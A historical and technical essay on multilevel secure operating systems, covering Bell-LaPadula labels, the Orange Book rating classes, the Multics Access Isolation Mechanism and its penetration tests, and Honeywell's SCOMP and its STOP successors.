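# Multilevel Secure Operating Systems and Their Deployment Record

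## Security labels, access rules and the Orange Book classes

A multilevel secure operating system holds data of several classifications on one computer and serves users who are not all cleared to see all of it. It attaches a label to every file and every running program, compares labels at each access, and blocks any access that would pass classified data to someone not cleared for it. Users cannot turn off this check, even for files they own. The US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of the founding work in the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1983 the Department of Defense published a scale for rating commercial products that used the idea, and people called it the Orange Book after its cover. The department expected computer makers to earn higher ratings and customers to buy the resulting products, but few makers or customers did so.

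### One machine, several classifications

Time-sharing created a security problem for defense agencies. Earlier computers ran jobs in batches, one program after another, and the agencies could lock the whole installation in a vault. A time-sharing machine kept many users' programs and data in main memory together, while the users sat at terminals in other rooms or buildings. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first clear statement of the military's worry to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile." Peters pointed out that the memory protection then on the market stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it.

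By 1970 two parts of the Air Force wanted people to be able to use a computer that also held data they weren't cleared to see, as Steven Lipner (2015) recounts from his time on the project in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to classify a mission flown by the same aircraft and crews. It wanted its uncleared users to stay on the computer during those missions. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. The center later bought Honeywell's Multics for this purpose.

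Without an operating system that could keep classification levels apart, every option was expensive. The Multics developer Tom Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the military at first dedicated a whole computer to each classified application or cleared the machine completely between jobs. A third arrangement, "system high," required every user to hold a clearance for everything on the machine, and every printout carried the highest classification until a person had reviewed it. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson estimated that the lack of a multilevel system cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

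The Air Force could not buy a safer product either. A Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation had reported in February 1970 that the technology of the day could not protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users. The Ware report proposed security markings for users, terminals, files and jobs, but Major Roger Schell, who commissioned the Anderson panel, thought it offered "almost nothing by way of solutions." Anderson's panel found that every attempt by hired attackers to break into an existing system had succeeded. Marvin Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that repaired systems were easier to break into the second time, because the patches introduced new flaws. The panel recommended an $8 million research program to design security in from the start.

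### Labels and dominance

A label has two parts. One is a level from an ordered list: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, which have no order among themselves and mark subjects that need separate permission, such as nuclear weapons. Write a label as (*l*, *C*), with *l* the level and *C* the set of categories. Then label A dominates label B when

*l*(A) ≥ *l*(B) and *C*(A) ⊇ *C*(B).

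Both conditions have to hold, so some pairs of labels have no order at all. Take two categories, Nuclear and Crypto, and four labels:

- P = (Top Secret, {Nuclear, Crypto})
- Q = (Top Secret, {Crypto})
- R = (Secret, {Nuclear})
- S = (Confidential, { })

P dominates the other three, and Q and R each dominate S. Neither Q nor R dominates the other, because Q has the higher level but lacks R's Nuclear category. An analyst working at Q therefore cannot read a Secret file about nuclear weapons.

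A report written from a Q file and an R file needs a label that dominates both. The lowest such label has the higher of the two levels and the union of the categories, which here gives P. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s, automatically gave each new file the lowest label that dominated everything its user had opened in the session. Schaefer, who worked on ADEPT-50, says the policy confused and frustrated its Pentagon users. The worst problem was that people would create or edit a file, close it, and find that they could not open it again.

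### The two Bell-LaPadula rules

Between 1972 and 1976, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, developed the model that most later systems followed. In this model, each subject (a user or a process running for one) and each object (a file or other container of data) has a label.

- **No read up:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. Bell and LaPadula called this the simple security property.
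- **No write down:** a subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's. They called this the \*-property, pronounced "star property."

Paper files had needed only the first rule, because the military trusted a cleared officer not to copy Secret paragraphs into an unclassified folder. But nobody could extend that trust to every program the officer ran. Daniel Edwards, the NSA's representative on the Anderson panel, used the name "Trojan horse" for a program that does its advertised job and secretly does something else.

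The Pentagon's requirement provides an example of the attack. A programmer with a Secret clearance writes a forecasting model, and an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs it on a file called *targets*. Suppose first that the computer controls access only through permissions that each file's owner sets.

1. The analyst sets the permissions on *targets* so that nobody else can read it.
2. The programmer creates an empty file called *drop*, lets the analyst write to it, and keeps the right to read it.
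3. The analyst runs the model, which acts with the analyst's permissions. It reads *targets*, prints a forecast, and quietly copies *targets* into *drop*.
4. The programmer opens *drop*.

Every one of those accesses was allowed. The analyst's permissions protected the original file and had no hold over a copy.

Labels prevent this leak even if nobody suspects that the model contains hidden code. Here, *targets* and the analyst's process are labeled Top Secret, and *drop* is Secret because the programmer works at Secret. The model can still read *targets*, but the system refuses to let it write to *drop* because Secret does not dominate Top Secret. If *drop* were Top Secret instead, the copy would succeed, but the programmer could not read it. If the analyst ran the model at Secret, it could not open *targets*.

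The protection applies only between labels. A Trojan horse can still copy one Top Secret file into another Top Secret file that more people may open, and Schaefer regards this as intrinsic to information flow within a single label and impossible to remove by design. The two rules also protect only secrecy. As Bell and LaPadula stated them, the rules let a Secret process write to a Top Secret file, so a program could damage data it had no right to see.

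Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem, which states that if a system starts in a secure state and every change of state obeys the rules, it stays secure. An evaluator could then check the allowed changes one at a time instead of having to imagine every possible attack. This was the main attraction for Schell, who had watched people spend millions of dollars on securing systems by informal means "to no real avail."

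### Trusted processes and covert channels

Real systems could not follow the rules everywhere. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite the print spooler, the program that sends files to printers. It has to read Top Secret files, so it must run at Top Secret, but the no-write-down rule then prevents it from putting a Secret file in the queue for a Secret printer. The designer can build a separate printing path for every level or exempt the spooler from the rule.

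Designers chose the exemption, and a program that has one is called a trusted process. Backup programs, network interfaces and programs that lower a document's label after review also need exemptions. Each exemption adds to the work of showing that the system is secure, because someone must show that the exempt program will not mix data of different levels, even under attack. Lipner concluded that the systems were unusable without these exemptions, but that the exemptions made the mathematical model unsound.

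The other difficulty was the covert channel, in which a program leaks data through a shared resource not meant to carry messages. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the idea in the open literature in 1973. Suppose a Trojan horse running at Top Secret and a program belonging to an uncleared user can both read the same unclassified file. As is good practice, the system blocks writing to a file while anyone is reading it. The Trojan horse reads the file to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. The uncleared program keeps trying to write and takes each refusal as a 1, so data leaks even though neither program breaks either rule.

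That example is a storage channel. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, for instance by holding the processor until an agreed moment on the system clock. Such channels are usually slow, and other users' activity adds noise. Closing them all proved infeasible because a time-sharing system has to share some resources, and giving each level its own apparent copy of a resource slowed the machine for everyone. The team that built a secure version of IBM's VM/370 concluded that the practical aim was to reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths."

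### The reference monitor

Label rules protect data only as well as the code that enforces them. The Anderson report of October 1972 took up Schell's idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. The panel required that the mechanism be tamperproof, be invoked on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

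A security kernel is the hardware and software that put this into practice. Its software runs directly on the hardware, beneath the rest of the operating system, and every request that affects security has to go through the kernel. Schaefer remembers researchers repeating that if "the good guys" wrote the kernel, an enemy could write everything else. MITRE's demonstration kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer had about 20 subroutines and around 1,000 instructions. A small kernel also meant fewer developers to vet and less code where one of them could hide a backdoor.

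Later kernels grew larger. A processor scheduler needs information about activity at every level, so it can leak that information, as can spoolers and the other trusted processes. By the late 1970s researchers had begun to use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software on which enforcement of the policy depends. Schaefer thinks the term was vague from the start and that adopting it let designers drop Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be simple enough to check.

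### What each Orange Book class added

The Orange Book is the DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), which the department reissued as a formal standard in December 1985. The center, a unit of the NSA, was later renamed the National Computer Security Center (NCSC). Its staff had argued over whether vendors should pick requirements from a menu to suit each application. Schell, who favored a short, ordered set of fixed classes, won by arguing that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs.

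The Orange Book has seven classes. Class D is for products that fail to qualify for a higher class. C1 requires passwords and basic owner-set permissions. From C2 upward, each class keeps all the requirements of the classes below it and adds features (things the system does) or assurance (reasons to believe it does them correctly).

| Class | Features | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Permissions that can admit or exclude a single user; an audit log that ties actions to individuals | Tests for obvious ways around the protection |
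| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels, and mandatory access control over a defined set of users and files; accurate labels on exported data | An informal statement of the security policy; removal of flaws found in testing |
| B2, Structured Protection | Mandatory control over all subjects and objects; stronger login protection; support for separate administrator and operator functions | A formal policy model; a trusted computing base with a clear internal structure; covert channel analysis; strict control of changes |
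| B3, Security Domains | A security administrator; audit that signals suspicious events; trusted recovery after failure | A trusted computing base that meets the reference monitor requirements and leaves out code that security does not need |
| A1, Verified Design | Nothing new | A formal specification of the design, with proof that it fits the policy model; secure distribution to customers |

Van Vleck adds a detail about covert channels: B2 called for analysis of storage channels, and timing channels came in only at B3.

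In the higher Orange Book classes, a buyer pays mostly for confidence in the security features. Vendors could earn credit for single features from a higher class, but the NSA's evaluation staff warned in the *TCSEC Criteria Concepts FAQ* (1999) that a B1 product with one B2 feature gives much less confidence in that feature than a B2 product does.

Even at A1, the proof covers only the design, not the code. An early draft included an A2 class that also required proof of the code, but the center dropped it as beyond the state of the art. Proving code was slow work, and MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that trained specialists, of whom there were probably fewer than 200, could verify two to six lines a day. At that rate, a 4,000-line program would take between 670 and 2,000 working days, and the kernels then under development were much larger. The theorem-proving researchers Robert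 Boyer and J. Strother Moore still called design-only proof a "travesty." Peter Neumann of SRI International defended it, arguing that proof of the code means nothing if the specification is wrong and that finding design flaws brings the quickest benefit.

B1 matters most for what vendors went on to sell, but the people who wrote it did not think much of it. Schaefer, then the center's chief scientist, says they knew it as "MAC with Training Wheels" (MAC is mandatory access control). It was essentially a C2 product with labels on some of its users and files. Lipner writes that the staff assumed vendors would start at B1 and then move on to B2 and above, where the interesting work was. The first public draft, in May 1982, did not require B1 systems to stop a program from writing down. The final version restored that rule so that software written for a B1 system would run under the same rules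 on a B2 system. A B1 product therefore enforces both Bell-LaPadula rules, but its maker does not have to restructure the underlying operating system or look for covert channels.

### Choosing a class by risk index

The Orange Book did not tell a buyer which class to ask for. That came in June 1985, with the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985). The method compares the least cleared user with the most sensitive data:

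risk index = R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>

R<sub>min</sub> rates the least cleared user: 0 for no clearance, 2 for Confidential, 3 for Secret, 4 or 5 for Top Secret depending on the depth of the background check, 6 for access to one category and 7 for access to several. R<sub>max</sub> rates the data: 0 for unclassified, 2 for Confidential, 3 for Secret and 5 for Top Secret, with higher ratings for data in categories that some users may not see. The jump from 3 to 5 reflects the official definitions, which say that losing Secret data does "serious" damage to national security and losing Top Secret data does "exceptionally grave" damage. If R<sub>max</sub> minus R<sub>min</sub> is zero or less, the index is 0, or 1 if there are categories that some users may not see.

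| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (system high) | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

An environment is closed if the application developers hold adequate clearances and the site controls changes well enough to keep malicious code out, and open otherwise.

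In the Pentagon's case, with Top Secret data and users with Secret clearances, R<sub>max</sub> is 5 and R<sub>min</sub> is 3, so the index is 2 and the minimum is B2 in either environment. If the data includes one Top Secret category that some users may not see, R<sub>max</sub> rises to 6, and an open environment needs B3. With two such categories, it needs A1. The Military Airlift Command's wish to combine uncleared users and Secret missions gives an index of 3, which means B3 in an open environment. The center contradicted itself on uncleared users and Top Secret data, which give an index of 5. Its main table excludes the combination, but a companion volume issued the same day allows it on an A1 system in a closed environment.

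B1 was acceptable for multilevel use only at an index of 1, for example with Secret data and users cleared only for Confidential. Even at that index, the DoD Computer Security Center required B2 if the data was classified and some users had no clearance, or if the machine held more than two kinds of compartmented information. The center wrote in the companion volume, *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), that a system with an index of 2 needs more trust than anyone can place in B1.

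The same volume gives an example of how little a B1 system's labels could be trusted outside the machine. A B1 system holds Secret data and serves users cleared for Confidential, which the rules allow. It prints a report labeled unclassified. A person must check the report before anyone sends it to an uncleared reader. Without that check, the reader would count as an indirect user of the system, and the index would rise from 1 to 3.

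## Multics and the Access Isolation Mechanism at the Pentagon

The Air Force Data Services Center ran computers for Air Force headquarters and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In 1973 it still kept classification levels apart by using a separate machine for each clearance, which wasted capacity. It wanted its Secret-cleared programmers and Top Secret analysts to share one machine. A team from Honeywell, the Air Force and MITRE spent that summer working out how to do this on Multics. *Design for Multics Security Enhancements* (Whitmore, Bensoussan et al., 1973) set the standard that users with different clearances should have no way to pass information on the shared machine that they would not have on two separate ones.

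MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began Multics in 1965 as a "computing utility" for many customers to share, and Honeywell acquired it along with General Electric's computer business. Multics already had two strong protections. Each file, called a segment, had an access control list naming who could read, write or run it. Multics also divided code into eight rings of privilege, with the operating system's core in ring 0, some administrative services in ring 1 and ordinary user programs in ring 4. Code in an outer ring could enter an inner one only through fixed entry points called gates. Neither protection stopped people who controlled a file from giving it to anyone they liked.

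### The 1974 penetration

Honeywell at first declined to do the work because it thought Multics was secure enough. Roger Schell and Paul Karger, a young Air Force officer who had written an MIT thesis on Multics, attacked the system to provide evidence that it was not. The Air Force published their results in 1974.

Karger and Schell found flaws in the Multics hardware and software, but they considered the trap door they had planted more important. A trap door is hidden code that lets its author past the protection. *Thirty Years Later*, their 2002 retrospective, describes how they planted it in the Multics development system at MIT and Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon with everything else. They had disarmed it, but changing one instruction would have made it harmful. Their original report contained a hint about the trap door, yet nobody found it until about a year after the report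 was published, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at a General Motors site.

Karger and Schell concluded that mandatory access control would make Multics good enough for a "relatively benign environment," which in practice meant a site where every user held a clearance. They thought Honeywell had to rebuild the system around a security kernel before it was fit for open use, with professional attackers among the users. This conclusion was no surprise, since Schell had been arguing for kernels since the Anderson panel. But the trap door supports it, because label checks don't protect anything if an attacker has altered the code that makes them.

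The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) later attributed every problem the attack had identified to the old GE-645 processor, which left ring enforcement to software. That does not explain the trap door, which reached a Pentagon machine whose newer processor had rings built into the hardware.

### How files and processes got their labels

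Honeywell called its addition the Access Isolation Mechanism, or AIM, and first released it in 1976. It supported eight levels and 18 categories, compared with seven levels and 16 categories in the 1973 design. Each site chose the names of its levels and categories. MITRE's *A Security Compliance Study of the Air Force Data Services Center Multics* (1976) gives Crypto and NATO as examples of categories.

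Multics stored a segment's label twice, once in the directory that contained the segment and once in the disk's table of contents. Only the trusted computing base could write to either place. If the two copies disagreed after a crash, the system took the segment out of service until a security administrator resolved the conflict. Other protected tables listed the range of labels that each terminal line, printer, tape and disk could handle.

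A process got its label when the user logged in and kept it until the process ended. Labels therefore did not rise during a session as they did in ADEPT-50, but a user who needed a different label had to start a new process. The user could request a label or accept a default. Multics allowed the login only if the label fell within all four ranges: those for the person, the project, the person's work on that project, and the terminal line. A Top Secret analyst at a terminal limited to Secret could therefore get only a Secret process. The terminal limit also made stolen passwords less useful, because a thief with a Secret clearance could not get into a room with a Top Secret terminal.

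### What happened when a program opened a file

AIM compared the label of the process with the label of whatever it wanted to use.

| Operation | Condition on labels |
| --- | --- |
| Read or run a segment; list a directory | The process's label dominates the object's |
| Write to a segment; add or delete entries in a directory | The two labels are equal |
| Add a message to a mailbox; send a signal to another process | The label of the message or receiving process dominates the sender's |

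The rule in the second row is stricter than the Bell-LaPadula rules because Whitmore and colleagues prohibited writing upward to files, which guarded against sabotage. Messages could still go upward because adding one does not damage those already there.

For a segment, the check worked as follows:

1. A program refers to a segment for the first time. The processor finds no valid descriptor for it (a record of where the segment is and what the process may do with it) and passes control to ring 0.
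2. Ring 0 compares the two labels, then consults the access control list and the ring limits. All three must allow the access.
3. Ring 0 writes the resulting permissions into a descriptor.
4. The processor checks every later reference against that descriptor. If someone changes the access to the segment, the system invalidates the descriptor, and the next reference starts again at step 2.

Multics made the slow comparison only once, and hardware then enforced the result. The National Computer Security Center described the overhead of security in Multics as "insignificant."

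These checks kept a Trojan horse in a programmer's model from copying an analyst's Top Secret data into a Secret file, but they would not have stopped every trick. For example, if the analyst started the model in a Secret process, the model could imitate the system's response to a request for a Top Secret session, and the analyst might then type Top Secret data into a Secret file. Whitmore and colleagues knew how to prevent this, but decided that among cleared users the risk did not justify the inconvenience. They based the whole design on the assumption that no user would make a "malicious, concerted" effort to get around the controls. By the time of the B2 evaluation, a site could close this gap by making users log in again to change labels.

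### Directories and upgraded objects

Directories were harder to protect than files because their names, sizes and dates can carry messages. Multics gave every segment the label of the directory that contained it. A new directory normally got its parent's label, but its creator could choose a higher one, making it what Multics called an upgraded directory. Upgraded directories allowed a Top Secret area to exist inside a Secret or unclassified one.

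Labels could stay the same or rise as one moved down the directory tree, but never fall. If an unclassified directory sat inside a Secret one, a Secret process could rename the Secret directory and so change the unclassified directory's full path name. An unclassified process could watch these changes and read a message from them. For similar reasons, the name of an upgraded directory carried its parent's lower label, and only a process at that label could change it.

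Disk quotas could also leak information. Multics charged the space that files used to a directory higher in the tree, where a process with a lower label might read the total. The 1973 team therefore gave every upgraded directory its own quota. This hid the size of the files inside, but Multics still charged the parent for the space taken by the directory's list of entries. A Trojan horse could add entries until the list reached a chosen length between one and 64 pages, and so pass six bits, or roughly one character. A confederate at the lower label then had to delete and recreate the directory before the Trojan horse could send another character. The team left this channel open because closing it would have meant redesigning the quota system.

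The finished product had another small leak. A process could try to delete a directory with a higher label, and because the attempt succeeded only if the directory was empty, the result revealed whether it contained anything. Multics logged the failed attempts.

In the 1973 design, each mailbox had a single label, which was awkward for anyone who worked at two levels. The team considered labeling each message separately and having ring 1 enforce the rules, but decided against it because someone would then have to certify all the code in ring 1. Honeywell later labeled messages separately anyway, and by the time of the B2 evaluation ring 1 held about 60,000 lines of trusted code.

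### Why every copy included labels

The Air Force wanted a standard commercial Multics rather than a special government version, because it expected the standard product to cost less and to benefit from the maintenance Honeywell did for other customers. So, as Van Vleck explains, Honeywell put AIM into every Multics it shipped, with all users and data set to one label, SYSTEM_LOW. The checks still ran at universities and car companies, but they always passed because every label was the same. A site that wanted to use labels raised the system's ceiling and registered some users above the lowest label.

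Every Multics customer had the AIM controls, which Karger and Schell consider a major advantage over later systems, whose makers sold label enforcement as an option that many application developers had never heard of. They argue that Multics developers therefore had to make their programs work with the controls. That is probably true of developers who knew about AIM. But a program that would fail on a machine with mixed labels would show no problem at a site where everything was SYSTEM_LOW.

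### Two multilevel machines in a closed building

The Data Services Center eventually installed six Multics mainframes. Only two of them held data of more than one level.

Much of the protection came from outside the operating system. Everyone with physical access to the central computer, the terminals' wiring or the communication lines needed a Top Secret clearance, and every registered user needed at least a Secret one. The Air Force guarded all the terminal rooms to the Top Secret standard, even those used only for Secret work, and encrypted the lines connecting them to the computer. Users could not mount their own tapes or disks. Whitmore and colleagues did not claim that the system would resist penetration, and they planned an acceptance test that would show only that the controls existed.

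In 1976, MITRE compared Multics's features with the Defense Department's security rules and found that the system could handle unclassified through Top Secret data if every user was cleared for Secret or Top Secret. The evaluation was not independent, because MITRE had helped design the controls, and it did not include an attempt to break in. The two machines gave the Pentagon what it had asked for, but they are evidence only of how labels worked among people the government already trusted with secrets.

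### Project Guardian and the kernel that nobody built

Schell started Project Guardian in 1975 to produce a version of Multics that people could audit, which his attack had shown was necessary. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force worked on it. In 1974 ring 0 contained about 44,000 lines of code, with another 10,000 or so in trusted processes. Much of this code had nothing to do with security. For example, the dynamic linker, which connects programs to the subroutines they call, was in ring 0 because the designers had thought it would run more efficiently there.

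Teams at Honeywell and MIT worked out how to move such functions out of the kernel. Their prototypes suggested that the kernel could shrink by half, but with a noticeable loss of speed. Van Vleck writes that recovering the speed and putting the changes into the product would have taken much more work from the Multics developers, and nobody had the resources to fund it. Schell's program also paid for SCOMP, a secure front-end computer for Multics.

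By then the Air Force had also withdrawn. In August 1976 it received an order to stop its computer security work, including the kernel project. Karger and Schell say the order came from Air Force Systems Command, while Van Vleck attributes it to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Karger and Schell thought the work had been successful and cheap and had the support of user agencies in all three services.

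The National Computer Security Center counted about 149,000 lines of code in ring 0 of the version of Multics it evaluated, and about 635,000 in the entire trusted computing base. The Anderson panel's third requirement called for complete analysis, which was impossible with that much code. Class B2 did not require such analysis, but B3 did, and to reach B3 Honeywell would have had to do the restructuring planned under Guardian.

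### Dockmaster

The NSA also ran Multics, on a machine called Dockmaster that it shut down in 1998. The people who ran the Orange Book evaluations used Dockmaster to write reports and argue about what the criteria meant. Marvin Schaefer remembers one dispute over whether a system had to erase a page of memory as soon as a file released it, or could wait until just before assigning it to another file. Management usually settled such disputes by decree.

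Olin Sibert, a consultant on the Multics evaluation team, recalls in Van Vleck's history that Dockmaster's managers replaced the 18 independent categories with nine, plus one choice from a list of 510 more. A site could give at most 18 groups their own category under the original scheme, while the new one could separate hundreds, provided that nobody needed to belong to two groups on the list of 510.

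### What the B2 evaluators found

The center's senior staff had modeled the B2 requirements on the Pentagon's Multics and expected the system to pass. They also expected attackers to penetrate it more than once.

The attacks took place between February and July 1984. According to the National Computer Security Center, the team listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. About three-quarters of those confirmed were not exploitable "in any meaningful fashion." All 70 were coding mistakes, mostly simple ones, rather than design errors. Functional tests later exposed about 72 more flaws, most of them harmless.

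Sibert recalls that the team expected to find nothing serious. After one day of brainstorming, Sibert wrote an attack that used a link, a file shortcut with room for a 168-character path name. The path name contained a forged directory entry, which ring 0 accepted as real, and this let Sibert create a gate into ring 0. The team found five flaws that gave an attacker full control, including this one. Another was in a routine that took a ring number from the user and checked that it was not too low, but did not check whether it was too high. An attacker could use it to make ring 0 write data past the end of a table.

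The center's summary of the test results does not mention these five. The official count was 70 confirmed flaws, while Sibert remembers the five and "a dozen or so" minor bugs. Sibert's total is about a quarter of the official one, so it may leave out the flaws that nobody could exploit. The accounts of retesting are harder to reconcile. Class B2 required the evaluators to retest the system after repairs, and the center wrote that its team had examined the corrections and that they introduced no new problems. Sibert does not recall any deliberate retesting and says that most of the fixes were too simple to need it.

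All the attacks required a user who was already logged in, and the evaluation excluded network software. A hostile user inside the Pentagon could still have carried them out. The Pentagon's live machines ran the same release and held Top Secret data, so the evaluators wondered whether their list of flaws was itself classified, and Sibert had no clearance.

Covert channels also remained. One person who worked on the B2 effort found a way to write down and built a program that sent data from Top Secret to unclassified at up to 110 baud, or roughly 110 bits a second, which would transmit a 2,000-character page in about two and a half minutes. Honeywell responded with a limiter that counted suspicious events in each process, such as a mailbox growing or shrinking by a page. If 100 events took less than a second, the limiter slowed the process until the rate fell below 10 bits a second and wrote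 a message to the audit log. Under the original settings, a program that kept to 99 events a second would never have triggered it. If each event carried one bit, that program could have sent data almost as fast as the demonstration had, though a site could lower the settings.

Sibert considered the missing features more serious than the break-ins because they directly violated written requirements. Multics did not log successful accesses to data or properly control administrator roles. Honeywell also fell short on security tests, control of software changes and design documents. The company had sold Multics well enough without these things, and was less pleased to hear that they were missing than to hear about bugs.

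Honeywell filled some of the gaps during the evaluation, for example by writing about 385 functional tests. The center concluded that Multics met every B2 requirement, but noted that the design documents were incomplete and would be ready for the next release. Sibert says the team made many compromises to finish and relied heavily on promises of later work, especially on testing and documentation. Honeywell never did that work because the product was cancelled in June 1986, the month of the final report.

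## SCOMP and its descendants, from A1 kernel to guard product

The front-end computer that Honeywell designed for Multics under Project Guardian outlasted both the project and Multics. A front end carries traffic between a mainframe, its users' terminals and outside networks, so this one had to handle every classification that the mainframe held. *SFEP Subsystem Specification* (Bonneau, Carnall and Hall, 1976) proposed a Honeywell Level 6 minicomputer with a small security kernel and a new hardware unit, the Security Protection Module. Air Force Systems Command ended the work before the specification appeared. Air Force reviewers complained of inconsistencies and undefined terms, and the Air Force never approved the document, but it published the design to preserve the technology.

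Honeywell continued the project with other funding and called the machine SCOMP, for Secure Communications Processor. *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a survey of such projects by Carl Landwehr (1981) of the Naval Research Laboratory, lists SCOMP's sponsors as ARPA, the NSA, the Navy, the Defense Communications Agency and Honeywell.

### How the hardware checked an access

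SCOMP had four rings, with the kernel in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3. The Security Protection Module sat between the processor and memory and checked each reference as it translated the program's virtual address into a physical one. As in Multics, the kernel compared labels only when a program asked to map a segment into its address space. The hardware then enforced the permissions in the segment's descriptor.

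*A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987) gives the rules. A descriptor holds read, write and execute bits and three ring numbers, R1, R2 and R3. For example, a mail program in ring 3 might map a message whose read and write bits are both on, with R1 set to 1 and R2 set to 3.

1. The program refers to a virtual address, and the module intercepts it.
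2. The module finds the process's descriptor table and follows between one and three descriptors to the data. The first descriptor with its protection flag on sets the permissions.
3. If the program wants to read, the read bit must be on and its ring number must be no higher than R2. The program is in ring 3 and R2 is 3, so the module sends the physical address to memory.
4. If the program wants to write, the module refuses even though the write bit is on, because R1 reserves writing for more privileged rings. The refusal interrupts the program and starts a routine in ring 0.

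The module kept copies of descriptors in use, which saved it from fetching them from memory every time.

SCOMP also checked devices' access to memory. A disk or network controller can usually write to memory without going through the processor, so on most machines the software that drives it has to be trusted. On SCOMP, a process needed descriptors for both the device and the memory. In "premapped" mode, the module checked the memory range once, gave the device a physical address, and relied on it to stay within the range. In "mapped" mode, the module checked every transfer, which was slower but let the data cross segment boundaries. These checks let Honeywell allow ordinary programs to use the input and output instructions and keep all device handling except the file system's out of the kernel.

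Another instruction dealt with a common weakness in inner-ring code. A user's program may pass the kernel the address of data that the program has no right to access, so that the kernel will access it with its own greater rights. The new instruction made the module check the next access at the caller's ring or the kernel's, whichever was less privileged, but it helped only where the kernel's programmers remembered to use it.

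### Kernel, trusted software and user programs

Honeywell named the operating system STOP, for SCOMP Trusted Operating Program. Lester Fraim of Honeywell described its parts at a seminar in August 1981, and the slides are in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981). The kernel managed processes, segments and devices and enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules. Trusted software handled logins, label changes, auditing, backups and the user and terminal databases.

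Applications used the SCOMP Kernel Interface Package, or SKIP, which ran in ring 2. SKIP built files and directories out of the kernel's segments. As in Multics, labels could rise but not fall as one moved down the directory tree. Keeping the file system out of the kernel left less code to verify.

Calls to the kernel were slow. In Fraim's measurements, mapping a segment took 16.2 milliseconds, and even reading the system clock took about one.

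### What Honeywell proved for the A1 rating

Bonneau and colleagues had planned to verify the kernel in stages, from a mathematical model down to machine language. By 1981 Honeywell intended to prove only the top-level specification, which describes what each kernel call does but not how the code does it. Engineers wrote the specification in SPECIAL, a formal language from SRI International. Software tools turned the specification into formulas for a theorem prover to check.

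Fraim reported that the design proof was complete, but that the tool for generating the formulas had crashed on two modules, which created and started processes. Some formulas turned out to be false, and somebody had to work out why in each case, which Fraim called tedious. One cause was a covert channel, through which a program could signal to another by using up a shared resource. Honeywell made programs wait when a resource ran out, which reduced the channel but did not close it.

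The trusted software, which could break the kernel's rules, needed a separate proof. Benzel and Tavilla (1985), in *Trusted software verification*, noted that researchers knew much less about verifying such programs than about verifying kernels.

Honeywell asked for an evaluation of SCOMP in the summer of 1982, a year before the Orange Book came out. In December 1984, SCOMP became the first system to receive an A1 rating, and the final report followed in September 1985. In *Analysis of a kernel verification*, Benzel (1984) called it the first commercially available operating system with formal verification. That was true of the design, but nobody had proved that the code matched it, and as late as 1987 Landwehr and colleagues considered such proofs infeasible for large systems. For the code, the rating depended on testing. The evaluation report, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP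 Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), stated that Honeywell had corrected every flaw found in testing but did not guarantee that there were no others.

### Six possible uses and little software

Fraim's slides listed six possible uses for SCOMP: time-sharing, a guard between networks, a network front end, a database machine, a military message switch and secure word processing. Landwehr recorded MITRE and the NSA as planned sites, and MITRE intended to build a secure database on the machine. Honeywell does not seem to have published a sales figure.

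Most of these uses required application software, and SCOMP had little. Other kernel projects had tried to run existing programs by putting a UNIX emulator on top of the kernel. Landwehr found that no such system was yet fast enough for practical use. The most serious attempt, KSOS on the PDP-11, aimed to run at about half the speed of ordinary UNIX and fell far short. Honeywell therefore decided against a full emulator and offered only SKIP. That removed a slow layer, but customers had to write or adapt programs for an interface that no other computer used.

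### From Honeywell hardware to Intel and Linux

The same development group kept working on STOP while its parent company changed from Honeywell to HFSI, Wang Federal, DigitalNet and finally BAE Systems. The group's later products moved steadily toward ordinary hardware and familiar programming interfaces.

| Product | Hardware | Rating | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCOMP, STOP 2.1 | Level 6 with Security Protection Module | A1 | December 1984 |
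| XTS-200 | Honeywell DPS 6 Plus | B3 | 1992 |
| XTS-300 | Intel x86 | B3 | 1994, renewed for later versions until 2000 |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.0.E | Intel x86 | EAL4 augmented | March 2004 |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.1.E | Intel x86 | EAL5 augmented | March 2005 |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.4 | Intel x86 | EAL5 augmented | March 2008 (UK), July 2008 (US) |
| STOP 7.3.1 | Any x86 machine, real or virtual | EAL4 augmented | January 2012, expired May 2017 |
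| STOP 8.8.2 | Outside the evaluation | No EAL | September 2023, valid to September 2028 |

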